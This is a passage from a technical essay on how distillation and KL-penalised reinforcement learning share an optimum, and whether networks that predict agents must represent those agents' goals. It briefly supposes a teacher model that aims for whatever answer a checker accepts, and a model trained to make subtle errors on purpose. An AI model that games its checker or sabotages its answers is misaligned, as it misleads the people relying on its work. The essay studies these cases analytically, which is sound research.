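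All the right answers have the same factor, so p* keeps their relative probabilities. If the base model's correct solutions use algebra twice as often as geometry, so do those of p*. A right answer that the base model almost never writes stays rare relative to the others. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a limit on exploration, because this kind of training sharpens the approaches a model already uses most and suppresses its unusual ones.

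### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues point out that p* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/b) as the likelihood. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so they assume that rewards are never positive. Replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1 meets this condition without changing p*, because adding a constant to every reward changes only Z.

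The example with b = 0.5 corresponds to an examiner who passes every right answer and 13.5% of the wrong ones. An answer that the base model writes and the examiner passes has a 65% probability of being right. With b = 0.25, the examiner passes only 1.8% of wrong answers. As b approaches zero, so does the share of wrong answers that pass, and p* approaches the base model conditioned on being right.

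Rejection sampling produces this limiting case directly. If someone samples many answers from the base model and discards the wrong ones, each right answer's share of the remainder is its original probability divided by 0.2, the base model's total probability of answering correctly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, among all policies that are always right, the resulting policy has the smallest divergence from the base model. DeepSeek filtered its teacher's reasoning traces in much the same way, but also selected them for language and formatting.

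This result mathematically supports the idea that a model trained on human preferences is still a predictor that has received extra evidence. Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that the penalised method works because it matches distributions. Their reasons are that training on reward alone leads to collapse, while other methods that match distributions succeed without reinforcement learning.

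But the equivalence holds in both directions. A policy that maximises penalised reward still does so when it is described as a posterior, and the "evidence" in that posterior is only the reward in another form. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain some observations, such as the finding that average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during preference training.

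### Predicting the optimum's output

Suppose a second model, the student, trains its policy π by cross-entropy on answers sampled from p*. Its average loss is the entropy of p* plus KL(p* ‖ π), so it is lowest only when π equals p*. The best possible policy is therefore the same for both models, even though the teacher reached p* through rewards and the student received none.

The table continues the example. The losses count only whether the answer is right, and each student matches its training text perfectly.

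| Source of the student's training text | Right answers | Student's loss on that text | Student's loss on the base model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| p* with b = 0.5 | 65% | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| p* with b = 0.25 | 93% | 0.25 | 2.16 |
| Base model, correct answers only | 100% | 0 | infinite |

All four students are calibrated to the text they learned from, because each gives right answers a probability equal to their frequency in that text. Three of them would be badly overconfident if used to predict the base model's text, and the last would be certain of something false 80% of the time. Similarly, a perfectly trained R1 student would be calibrated to its teacher's accepted traces, but this would not make it a good predictor of how people on the web solve problems.

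The argument assumes unlimited samples. With a finite set of traces, a model minimises the loss by reproducing those traces, and the student approaches p* only to the extent that it generalises from them.

The released students also differ from the example because they did not start from their teacher's base model. The optimum p* is a reweighting of one particular p₀, but the students were Qwen and Llama models trained on traces from a reweighted DeepSeek model. For reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, the optimum would be a reweighted Qwen. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's distilled version of that model did so much better than its reinforcement-learning version. Dev3, the checkpoint that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning its own base model on the traces, is the closest to the idealised case.

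When rewards are simply right or wrong, reinforcement learning and prediction training resemble each other at each step as well as at the optimum. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the model samples answers and each update raises the log-probability of the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues show that this update is a step of cross-entropy training on the model's own correct answers, scaled by its success rate. This kind of reinforcement learning is therefore rejection sampling followed by prediction training, repeated with new samples from the updated model. They prove that, even without a penalty, it converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting model. The proof requires the available policies to form an exponential family, which a neural network's policies generally do not.

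### How far DeepSeek's training was from the formula

The closed formula is a poor description of R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a coefficient b of 0.001, which gives a factor of exp(1,000) in the formula. With a factor that large, p* would be right practically every time on any question that the base model had a realistic chance of answering.

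DeepSeek also replaced the reference model, which plays the role of p₀, with the current policy every 400 steps. It says it did this to balance exploration and stability, since a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Replacing the reference model weakens the penalty further. If each round of training reached its optimum, the factors would multiply. Two rounds with b = 0.5 would then take the model in the example from 20% to 65% and then to 93%, the same as one round with b = 0.25. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps allowed 26 rounds, but it still failed 22% of the AIME 2024 problems. The penalty probably had less influence on where R1-Zero ended up than the answers it happened to sample and when training stopped.

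DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has a somewhat different optimum because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation and its penalty acts like the divergence taken in the opposite direction. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies at which it settles, ignoring its limits on the size of an update. For a model that starts with a 20% success rate, their formula for large groups gives 87% with b = 0.5, 96% with b = 0.25, and less than one wrong answer in a million with b = 0.001. The probability of every right answer to a question is still multiplied by the same factor, so the result is again the reference model reweighted towards success, but the strength of the reweighting now depends on how hard the question is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses the algorithm over repeated rounds with a fixed reference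 model and proves that, under mild conditions, the success rate settles above that of the reference.

Hubinger and colleagues are similarly cautious about the Bayesian result. They doubt that it is exact when developers restrict a model's drift by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty, and they consider such limiting results "only suggestive of in-practice behavior".

### Two directions of divergence

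The two objectives measure distance from p* in opposite directions. Off-policy distillation minimises the forward divergence KL(p* ‖ π), which is averaged over the teacher's text. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ p*), which is averaged over the model's own text. Both objectives have the same best policy, but a small student may be unable to match its teacher, and the two objectives can rank imperfect students differently.

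Suppose a teacher solves a problem by method A 49.5% of the time and by method B 49.5% of the time, and makes an error in the remaining 1%. One student nearly always uses A. Another uses both methods but often gets muddled.

| | Method A | Method B | Error | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| First student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
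| Second student | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |

The second student, which is wrong 40% of the time, has the lower forward divergence because it gives a reasonable probability to everything the teacher is likely to write. The first student has the lower reverse divergence because it rarely writes anything the teacher would not. Off-policy training of a student with too little capacity can therefore produce a model that predicts the teacher better but is worse at solving problems.

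Developers choose between the directions partly based on which samples they have. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reverse direction because that direction needs samples only from the model being trained, while the forward direction needs samples from p*, which are not available. Once a teacher exists to supply those samples, both directions are practical.

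### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation uses the reverse direction with a teacher in place of a reward. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token at that point. The advantage of a token, the number by which the update raises or lowers its probability, is

log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

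The advantage is +1.6 if the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 10%, and −3.0 if the teacher gives it 1% and the student 20%. When the student matches its teacher, every advantage is zero. The rest of the training uses ordinary reinforcement-learning software. The AI company Thinking Machines says in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that where this software already includes a penalty, replacing the reference model with the teacher takes a one-line change.

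The procedure is reinforcement learning, but it doesn't check whether an answer is right, and its target is still the teacher's distribution. In one of the company's examples, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and reached a wrong answer. The tokens that began the mistaken reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong answer itself did not, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

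A student trained this way does not quite fit the definition of a predictor by training, because it has no given text to predict. If training succeeds, it is a predictor by output of its teacher, as a perfect off-policy student would be. The training method therefore does not determine whether the finished model is a predictor by output.

Thinking Machines ran the most direct test of whether the two kinds of training can reach the same policy. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME 2024 score in fewer than 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and its reverse divergence from the teacher fell nearly to zero. The company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computation. In its interpretation, most of the computation in reinforcement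 learning goes to searching for a good strategy, and a student can skip that search. In another run, a student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem came close to its teacher's score.

Another experiment compared off-policy and on-policy distillation. The same base model reached 60% on AIME 2024 after off-policy training on 400,000 prompts with traces from a different reasoning model. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, off-policy training would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach the same score. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same off-policy student. The team reported a score of 74.4% for distillation and 67.6% for reinforcement learning, and distillation took a tenth of the computing time.

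These savings come from much denser feedback, since the teacher scores every token while a reward applies to a whole answer. Training the student on its own text also gives it practice in situations its own mistakes create. The off-policy stage is still useful because it can introduce ways of writing that the student would never sample.

On-policy distillation does not guarantee improvement, because the student moves towards whatever its teacher would write, even when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher such information, for example the solution to the problem. Across five reasoning models that served as their own teachers in this way, accuracy fell by up to 17% in relative terms. The trained models also checked their work and backtracked less often. A teacher that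 already has the solution has little need to reconsider, so a student that imitates it learns to reconsider less, even though it still needs to.

### Distillation in 2026

When DeepSeek released its R1 students, distillation was mainly a way to make small models from large ones. Developers now also use it to build their leading models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) attributes the change to the tendency of skills learned in one stage of reinforcement learning to decay in the next when a model is trained on several subjects. Many laboratories now train a separate expert for each subject and distill the experts into a single student. The experts are usually the same size as the student and descend from the same base model, so this practice fits the shared-optimum argument more closely than the R1 distillation did.

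| Model | Form of distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | On-policy | More than ten experts trained by reinforcement learning |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | On-policy | More than ten specialised models |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash | On-policy | Specialists in different subjects |
| GLM-5 | On-policy | An earlier checkpoint of the same model |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | On-policy | The same model with a hint added to its text |

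Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, learned from a larger teacher in the older way, and Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4 probably did something similar. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a loss that sums the student's reverse divergences from all the experts, giving the mathematics expert the most weight on mathematics and the coding expert the most on code. The loss compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, not only the one the student wrote, which makes training more stable. DeepSeek's main model is therefore now a student itself, so the question of what a student learns from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning applies to main models as well as small copies.

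Ordinary pretraining has also begun to include text from such teachers. DeepSeek did not deliberately add AI-written text to the 14.8 trillion tokens it used for its base model, but it found OpenAI answers among them and gave no figure for their share. OpenAI had trained its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, so a base model that predicts these answers well is already predicting a policy shaped by rewards. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert estimates that Stanford's Alpaca, an early public set of AI-written training examples from 2023, had about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had about 10 billion. These are fine-tuning sets, but anything published can end up in a later crawl of the web. The difference between a base model that predicts people and a student that predicts a reinforced policy is becoming a matter of degree.

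### Models short of the optimum

Prediction and reinforcement learning can share an optimum, yet the choice between them makes a large difference in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why this happens when models are trained on human preferences. The usual method trains a reward model on the preference data and then applies reinforcement learning, though neither step adds information beyond what the data contain. Swamy and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. This helps it find a good policy from limited data, an advantage that a comparison of optima leaves out.

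A model that starts at the optimum can still move away from it. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B to predict its own samples. Its average loss was already as low as it could be, but at every practical learning rate, training made it worse at following instructions. The company thinks the likely cause is that each finite batch differs a little from the model's true probabilities, so each update changes the model slightly, and the samples then no longer come from the current policy.

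The training method also affects how much of its earlier ability a student model loses. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by predicting correct solutions from DeepSeek R1. The model trained by prediction lost much more of its earlier ability on unrelated tests, and even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop. Across their experiments, the best predictor of this loss was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's. When they trained another model to predict the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, it kept as much of its earlier ability as the reinforcement-trained model had. This suggests that the damage came mainly from how much the R1 solutions differed from what the small Qwen model would have written, rather than from prediction itself.

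The two training methods can also produce different internal activity. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after prediction training, though the models had similar accuracy on the new task. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that two models are alike internally. The result does not show that two models at the shared optimum would differ internally, because these models had not reached a common policy.

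Because the two objectives can share an optimum, the absence of reward from a student's loss does not show that the student has failed to acquire a reward-trained agent's policy. At that optimum, the student's probabilities match its teacher's on the questions and partial answers that training covers, but the student could still behave differently elsewhere. The shared optimum also does not establish whether the student would have to represent what its teacher was trying to achieve.

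## Must a system that predicts an agent represent the agent's goals?

According to computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics concerned with how much of the past a predictor has to take into account, a perfect predictor must keep track of an agent's goal if the goal differs from case to case and affects what the agent will do. If every agent in the data has the same goal, a predictor can give the right probabilities without keeping track of it. These results show what information a network needs to reach the lowest possible loss, but a trained network may fall short of that ideal or contain more information than it requires.

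### Causal states and belief states

Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

P(future | history A) = P(future | history B)

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) illustrates this with strings of 0s and 1s. Tosses of a biased coin have a single causal state, because no past toss changes the odds of a future one. A process that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, one for each possible last symbol.

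If a predictor makes the same forecast after histories from two different causal states, it is wrong in at least one case, so its average loss is higher than it needs to be. Differences between histories within a causal state have no effect on the future, so a predictor can discard them without predicting any worse. The causal states are therefore the least a perfect predictor must keep track of. Any other summary of the past that predicts equally well contains the causal state, possibly along with unnecessary information.

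The definition covers the whole future, whereas a language model predicts one token at a time. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the difference with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell which of the two digits was random. Both should give the next digit a 50% chance of being 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", and has a 75% chance of being 1 if the observer saw "10". A predictor with limited memory has to keep track of this difference before it affects the next-digit forecast. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can look back at the whole text for each prediction, so it could in principle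 ignore the difference and work it out one token later.

The hidden states of the source in this example are the three positions in its cycle. A belief state is a probability distribution over a source's hidden states, given the history so far. To update it after a new token, an ideal observer multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the chance that a source in that state would produce the token and move to each possible next state. The observer then adds up the results for each next state and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The belief state always contains enough information to predict the future. It can contain more information than the causal state if two different belief states give the same predictions.

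Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this kind and found that a linear readout of the networks' internal activity recovered the belief states. One source produced two random digits followed by a digit that depended on whether they matched, which gave 36 possible belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's internal patterns tracked distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they tracked differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens.

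Transformers only approximate the ideal update. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in a one-layer network added a separate correction for each earlier token, instead of revising a single belief step by step. Later processing brought the result close to the correct belief states. The sources that generated the training data had only a few hidden states and were not agents, but the same mathematics applies when the hidden state is a goal.

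### An agent in a corridor

An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and wants to reach either the left end or the right end, with each goal equally likely. At every step, it moves towards its goal with 90% probability and away from it with 10%. A predictor sees the steps but not the goal.

After one step to the right, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.90 that the goal is the right end. The probability that the next step is also to the right is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. After two steps to the right, the belief is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988, and the probability of a third step to the right is about 0.89.

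| Steps right minus steps left | Belief that the goal is the right end | Probability that the next step is right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Each step to the right multiplies the odds in favour of the right end by nine, and each step to the left divides them by nine, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. The 1,024 possible histories of ten steps therefore fall into only 11 causal states, one for each possible difference between the numbers of right and left steps. A perfect predictor must distinguish these 11 states and can discard everything else.

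That difference is also the agent's position relative to its starting point. A researcher who found this number inside a network could correctly describe it either as a belief about the goal or as a record of where the agent is, and would have to vary the starting point to tell the two apart. Even when a predictor has to track an agent's goal, it may do so with a quantity that does not look like a goal.

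Here, a predictor that ignores the goal and always gives each direction a probability of 50% has a total loss of 6.93 over ten steps, while one that infers the goal as it goes has an average total loss of at most 3.94. If the agents moved towards their goals only 51% of the time, however, even knowing the goal in advance would reduce the loss by about 0.0002 per step, and a network with limited capacity would probably use its capacity for something else. How strongly training favours tracking a goal thus depends on how much the goal affects behaviour in the data.

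### When every agent has the same goal

Now suppose that every agent in the data wants to reach the right end. The probability of a step to the right is then 0.90 whatever steps came before, so there is only one causal state. A predictor that always answers "0.90" is perfect, though it remembers nothing and has no internal variable for the goal.

An agent responds to its circumstances, so the theory includes them by treating the agent as a system with inputs and outputs. Barnett and Crutchfield call the resulting model an epsilon-transducer. Two histories of inputs and outputs belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. The model consists of these causal states and a table that gives, for each state and input, the probability of each output and the state that follows.

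One of their examples is a transducer that copies or flips each bit it receives. It copies if it has received an even number of 1s since the last 0, and flips if the number is odd. The history can be arbitrarily long, but a predictor needs to track only whether that number is even or odd, so the transducer has two causal states.

Suppose the agent in the corridor moves by pressing a red or a blue button, and before each step a lamp shows which button currently moves it right. Agents that all want to reach the right end press the button the lamp shows 90% of the time. Their choices now vary with what would achieve their goal, but the transducer still has only one causal state, whose table contains the rule "press the button the lamp shows". If some agents wanted to reach the left end instead, a predictor would have to remember how often an agent had followed the lamp.

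A constant goal can therefore be part of the fixed mapping from situations to actions, in which case its effects in a neural network are in the weights. The definition of a causal state doesn't restrict how a network computes this mapping. The network could use a copied rule about lamps or work out each time which button leads to the right end, and either method would give the same probabilities.

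### Which goals vary in the traces?

In an R1 student's training data, the question is the input and the teacher's trace is the output. Some of what we might call the teacher's goals vary widely. One trace is an attempt to count the integer solutions of an equation, and another is an attempt to repair a program. Within a trace, the immediate aim changes every few sentences as the teacher tries a small case, checks a result or looks for a mistake. These goals affect the text that follows, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish them, and in this sense predicting the traces requires information about goals. But the problem is in the prompt, and the teacher usually states its current aim in words such as "let me check this for n = 3", so the student has to use this information but seldom has to infer it from indirect evidence.

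The disposition to reach a correct answer, by contrast, is like the goal of reaching the right end when every agent has that goal, so a perfect predictor needs no variable for it. Because of DeepSeek's filter, nearly all the reasoning traces come from a writer that was trying to be right and succeeded. The other samples, such as creative writing, have different standards of success, but the prompt shows which standard applies. Once the student has read the prompt, it has almost nothing left to learn about whether the writer is trying to do the task well.

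If DeepSeek had mixed in unlabelled traces from a second model trained to make subtle errors on purpose, the student would have had to infer from the steps so far which model was writing. Any variable that recorded this inference would have carried information about the writer's goal and changed the student's predictions for the rest of the trace.

Human text contains more of this kind of uncertainty than a single teacher's traces do. A person's reasons for writing may never appear on the page, so a model of human text has to treat them as a hidden state. The teacher, Dev2, generated its traces with fixed weights and from the same text that the student sees. If Dev2 computes something like a plan from that text, the student needs to compute something with the same effect on the next token, but it does not have to infer hidden intentions.

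### Removing a goal variable or fixing its value

This argument is about what a predictor needs, and it would apply most directly to a student model that started from random weights. The R1 student models, however, had already been pretrained on text by honest experts, careless students, satirists and frauds. If a network has a variable for the writer's aim, it may keep that variable during distillation, and training could fix it at the value that fits the traces.

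In the corridor, the required change can be small. A network that first learns from agents with both goals, and then from agents that all want the right end, could raise its initial belief that an agent wants the right end from 0.5 to 0.999 and leave the rest of its method unchanged. This would add at most about 0.001 to its average loss over a whole walk, however long. A network that deleted the belief and always output 0.90 would have almost the same loss.

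If an agent began with four steps to the left, the network that kept the variable would represent the left end as the agent's probable goal and put the probability of a step to the right at only 21%. The other network would still put it at 90%. An agent that wants the right end begins with four left steps only once in 10,000 walks, so the new data would give little reason to favour either network.

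A short fine-tune seems more likely to fix the variable's value than to remove the mechanisms that let it vary. Fixing the value requires only a small change, and removing mechanisms that the traces don't use would hardly lower the loss. We would also expect this from the persona selection model, according to which later training selects a character from those the model has already learned. But the loss on the traces does little to preserve unused mechanisms either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a small Qwen model lost much of its earlier ability when trained on R1's solutions, so training on the traces could damage the variable by accident.

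The variable once distinguished writers who try to be correct from writers who do not. If it remains in the student after distillation, it now stays at one value but would still influence the student's output, even though the distillation data alone would never have produced it. A researcher would need text from outside the traces to detect it, because it hardly changes within them.

### Predicting the agent, its environment or both

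What a predictor must represent depends on what it predicts. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts observations from the agent's actions. An agent model predicts actions from the agent's observations. A joint model predicts the sequence of actions and observations when a particular agent and environment interact. Each task groups histories differently, so each has its own causal states.

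In their example, the environment contains a hidden digit, 0 or 1. The action "reset" replaces the digit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the digit. If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, beliefs about the digit follow the same arithmetic as beliefs about the goal in the corridor. A reading of 1 after a reset gives a belief of 0.90 that the digit is 1, and a second reading of 1 after a hold raises it to 0.988. Further holds can bring the belief ever closer to certainty, so it can take infinitely many values. A complete environment model needs infinitely many causal states because it must forecast correctly after any number of holds.

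The agent in the example resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting, and if the reading is 0, it resets immediately. Predicting its actions requires knowing only which of three stages it has reached. The joint model needs five causal states because it must also predict the readings, which depend on the belief about the digit at each stage.

This agent never holds more than twice in a row, so most of the infinite environment model describes situations that do not arise. Baltieri and colleagues define a support-restricted model, which covers only the continuations that can occur when this agent and this environment interact. It assigns all others to a single failure state.

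| Model | Causal states in the example |
|---|---|
| Environment, for any actions | Infinitely many |
| Agent, for any observations | 3 |
| Agent and environment together | 5 |
| Environment, restricted to actions that occur | 6, including the failure state |
| Agent, restricted to observations that occur | 4, including the failure state |

They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted environment model, and that the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. The same holds for the restricted agent model. Here the restriction does not simplify the agent model, because the noisy sensor can produce any sequence of readings.

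An R1 student learned an agent model of its teacher, restricted to the questions DeepSeek used. This restriction could matter a good deal for whether the student represents the teacher's goals. One teacher might try to give true answers, while another might try to give whatever answer the checking program will accept. Both would write the same text on questions where the program is reliable. A complete agent model must distinguish the two teachers because it also has to cover questions the program gets wrong, but a model restricted to questions the program gets right can treat them as the same. Even a perfect score on the restricted task wouldn't establish what a student would do on the missing questions.

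### Many goals, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has studied this ambiguity for decades. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains more than one function, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, and every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero.

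Observing the agent in more situations can narrow the set of rewards that would explain its behaviour, when the agent is close to optimal in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. They showed that such an agent's reward can be identified from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates for future rewards.

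The ambiguity is worse when nobody knows how competent the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They assume that the observer already knows the policy and can predict every action perfectly. Even so, any reward function at all is compatible with that policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. An agent that always walks right along the corridor fits each of these descriptions:

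| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best route to the reward | For reaching the right end |
| Walks right whatever the reward is | None |
| Takes whichever step has the highest immediate reward | For each step to the right |
| Finds the best route away from the reward | For reaching the left end |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest description of an agent need not be the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, empty descriptions, such as "walks right whatever the reward is", are always within a small constant of the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues something from one that perfectly avoids the opposite. They conclude that we recognise one another's goals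 only because we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as rational.

The formula for penalised reinforcement learning shows how much the inferred reward depends on such assumptions. In the earlier example, training with b = 0.5 raised the share of right answers from 20% to 65%, which multiplied the odds of a right answer by 7.39. The logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and multiplying it by b gives a difference in reward of 1 between a right answer and a wrong one. This calculation requires the original model, the value of b and the knowledge that training maximised the reward. Someone who took b to be 1 would infer a difference of 2, and someone who thought that training had minimised the reward would infer −1. The student receives none of this information and does not need it to match the 65%.

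Knowing DeepSeek's actual reward would not be enough to determine Dev2's goal. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that a model trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike its training. The same behaviour can also fit different combinations of goals and beliefs. Levine gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza to a motorway. The drone may have a bad map, but one with an accurate map and a strange goal would fly the same route.

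This ambiguity doesn't affect a predictor's loss, because goals that lead to the same behaviour in the data also lead to the same loss. It matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred goal to choose new actions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that somebody who maximises a wrongly inferred reward may do at least half as badly as possible. Good prediction can therefore require a student to distinguish groups of goals, but not to identify which goal within a group is the teacher's.

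### Goals as a compact description

There is also a case for expecting a predictor to have more goal-like structure than the minimum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting something by attributing beliefs and desires to it the intentional stance. In his essay *True Believers*, he imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home. The human predicts at once that a car will arrive within the hour and that somebody will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the car's course over hundreds of metres, and cannot see how the human knew that the man would get back into the car after going into the shop.

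One objection is that the stance fits anything. We can predict a lectern by supposing that it wants to stay where it is. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett replied that the stance counts only where we need it for reliable and extensive prediction, and ordinary physics predicts a lectern just as well. By this standard, the agents that always prefer the right end of the corridor are rather like lecterns, since "steps right 90% of the time" predicts them as well as any statement about what they want. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) connects the stance to compression. It counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every detail, so beliefs and desires are real because they summarise a great deal of behaviour.

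Language models also have limited capacity, so they may benefit from the same kind of summary. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that they sometimes infer approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer, and that these inferences then affect what the models write. To demonstrate this, he trained a small network to predict 10,000 articles from an artificial encyclopedia, each with one unnamed author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. After five statements, a linear readout of the network's internal activity identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting activity to the average for authors of the first type, 89% of what it wrote was consistent with such an author.

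Andreas also cites a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit indicated whether a review was favourable. The unit matched reviewers' ratings 92% of the time, although the network was trained without ratings, and setting the unit by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. He cautions that these experiments reveal narrow features useful for particular tasks and not a general model of what writers want.

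Both data sets contain authors who differ. Andreas describes a desire as something independent of what the agent has observed but with high mutual information with its actions, meaning that knowing the desire helps predict them. A desire that every author shares has no mutual information with anything. If authors of one type had written all the articles in the encyclopedia, the readout would have had no difference between authors to find. His argument therefore applies well to the pretraining of the R1 students and less well to their distillation.

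Compactness could still favour representing a goal that never varies, if the circumstances vary enough. Suppose that every agent in a data set wants to leave a maze, and that the data contain 1,000 mazes with 100 junctions each. A table of the right turn at every junction would need 100,000 entries and would be useless in a new maze. A short program that searches for a route to the exit would predict the agents' turns in every maze. The program has no variable for which goal an agent has, but it uses the exit in every calculation. A network with limited capacity that is trained to predict many such agents might well learn something similar, and it would then contain a planner aimed at the agents' goal.

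This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The shortest program for an agent's policy may well consist of a planner and a reward. Their empty descriptions are short only because they reuse that program and relabel its entire output as a habit. One can tell whether the planner exists by examining the program, but not by observing the behaviour alone. For the same reason, whether a student contains its teacher's goal depends partly on the student's internal workings. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires only in relation to the strategy of a person trying to predict it. That may explain what we mean when we say that a student "wants" the right answer, but it does not establish what the student's weights compute.

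A short program can also predict such behaviour without searching for the goal. Somebody who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of many mazes without knowing where the exit is. A predictor of people who use this method needs only the rule about the wall, and it will still predict that most of them escape. Much of the technique in a mathematical trace may be similar. Trying small cases, substituting the answer back into the equation and starting again after a contradiction all tend to lead to correct answers, and a writer can do these things without considering why they work. DeepSeek's filter and its rewards both favoured habits that work. A student could learn many of these habits, apply them to new problems and reach the right answer without internally calculating what would make an answer right.

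## Do networks trained to predict agents in fact represent goals?

Small networks trained to predict agents do represent the agents' goals, at least when the goals differ from case to case. The experiments don't show whether this holds when every agent has the same goal, which is the case closest to an R1 student's training.

A goal representation is internal activity that carries information about which goal an agent has and that affects the network's output. To test whether the information is present, researchers train a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to read the goal from the network's activity. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, so researchers also change the activity and check whether the output changes as it would if the agent had a different goal.

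### Experts with unlabelled goals

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that a team at Google trained to predict agents in two simulated worlds. The first is a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, all placed at random in each episode. An expert has to step on certain colours in a set order without stepping on a wrong one. The colours form four fixed pairs, and visiting both colours of a pair in order is a subgoal. The training data covered 16 tasks, each a sequence of three subgoals, and the experts took the shortest routes.

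In the second world, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant visits coloured areas in a set order by applying forces to its eight joints. The expert controlling the ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with hints about the shortest route, and completed about 80% of its training tasks. Like the R1 students, the network that learned to predict this expert had a reward-trained teacher, but it started from random weights.

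The data in both worlds contained observations and actions but no rewards and no task or subgoal labels. The loss was the cross-entropy on the expert's next action, plus a weighted term for predicting the next observation.

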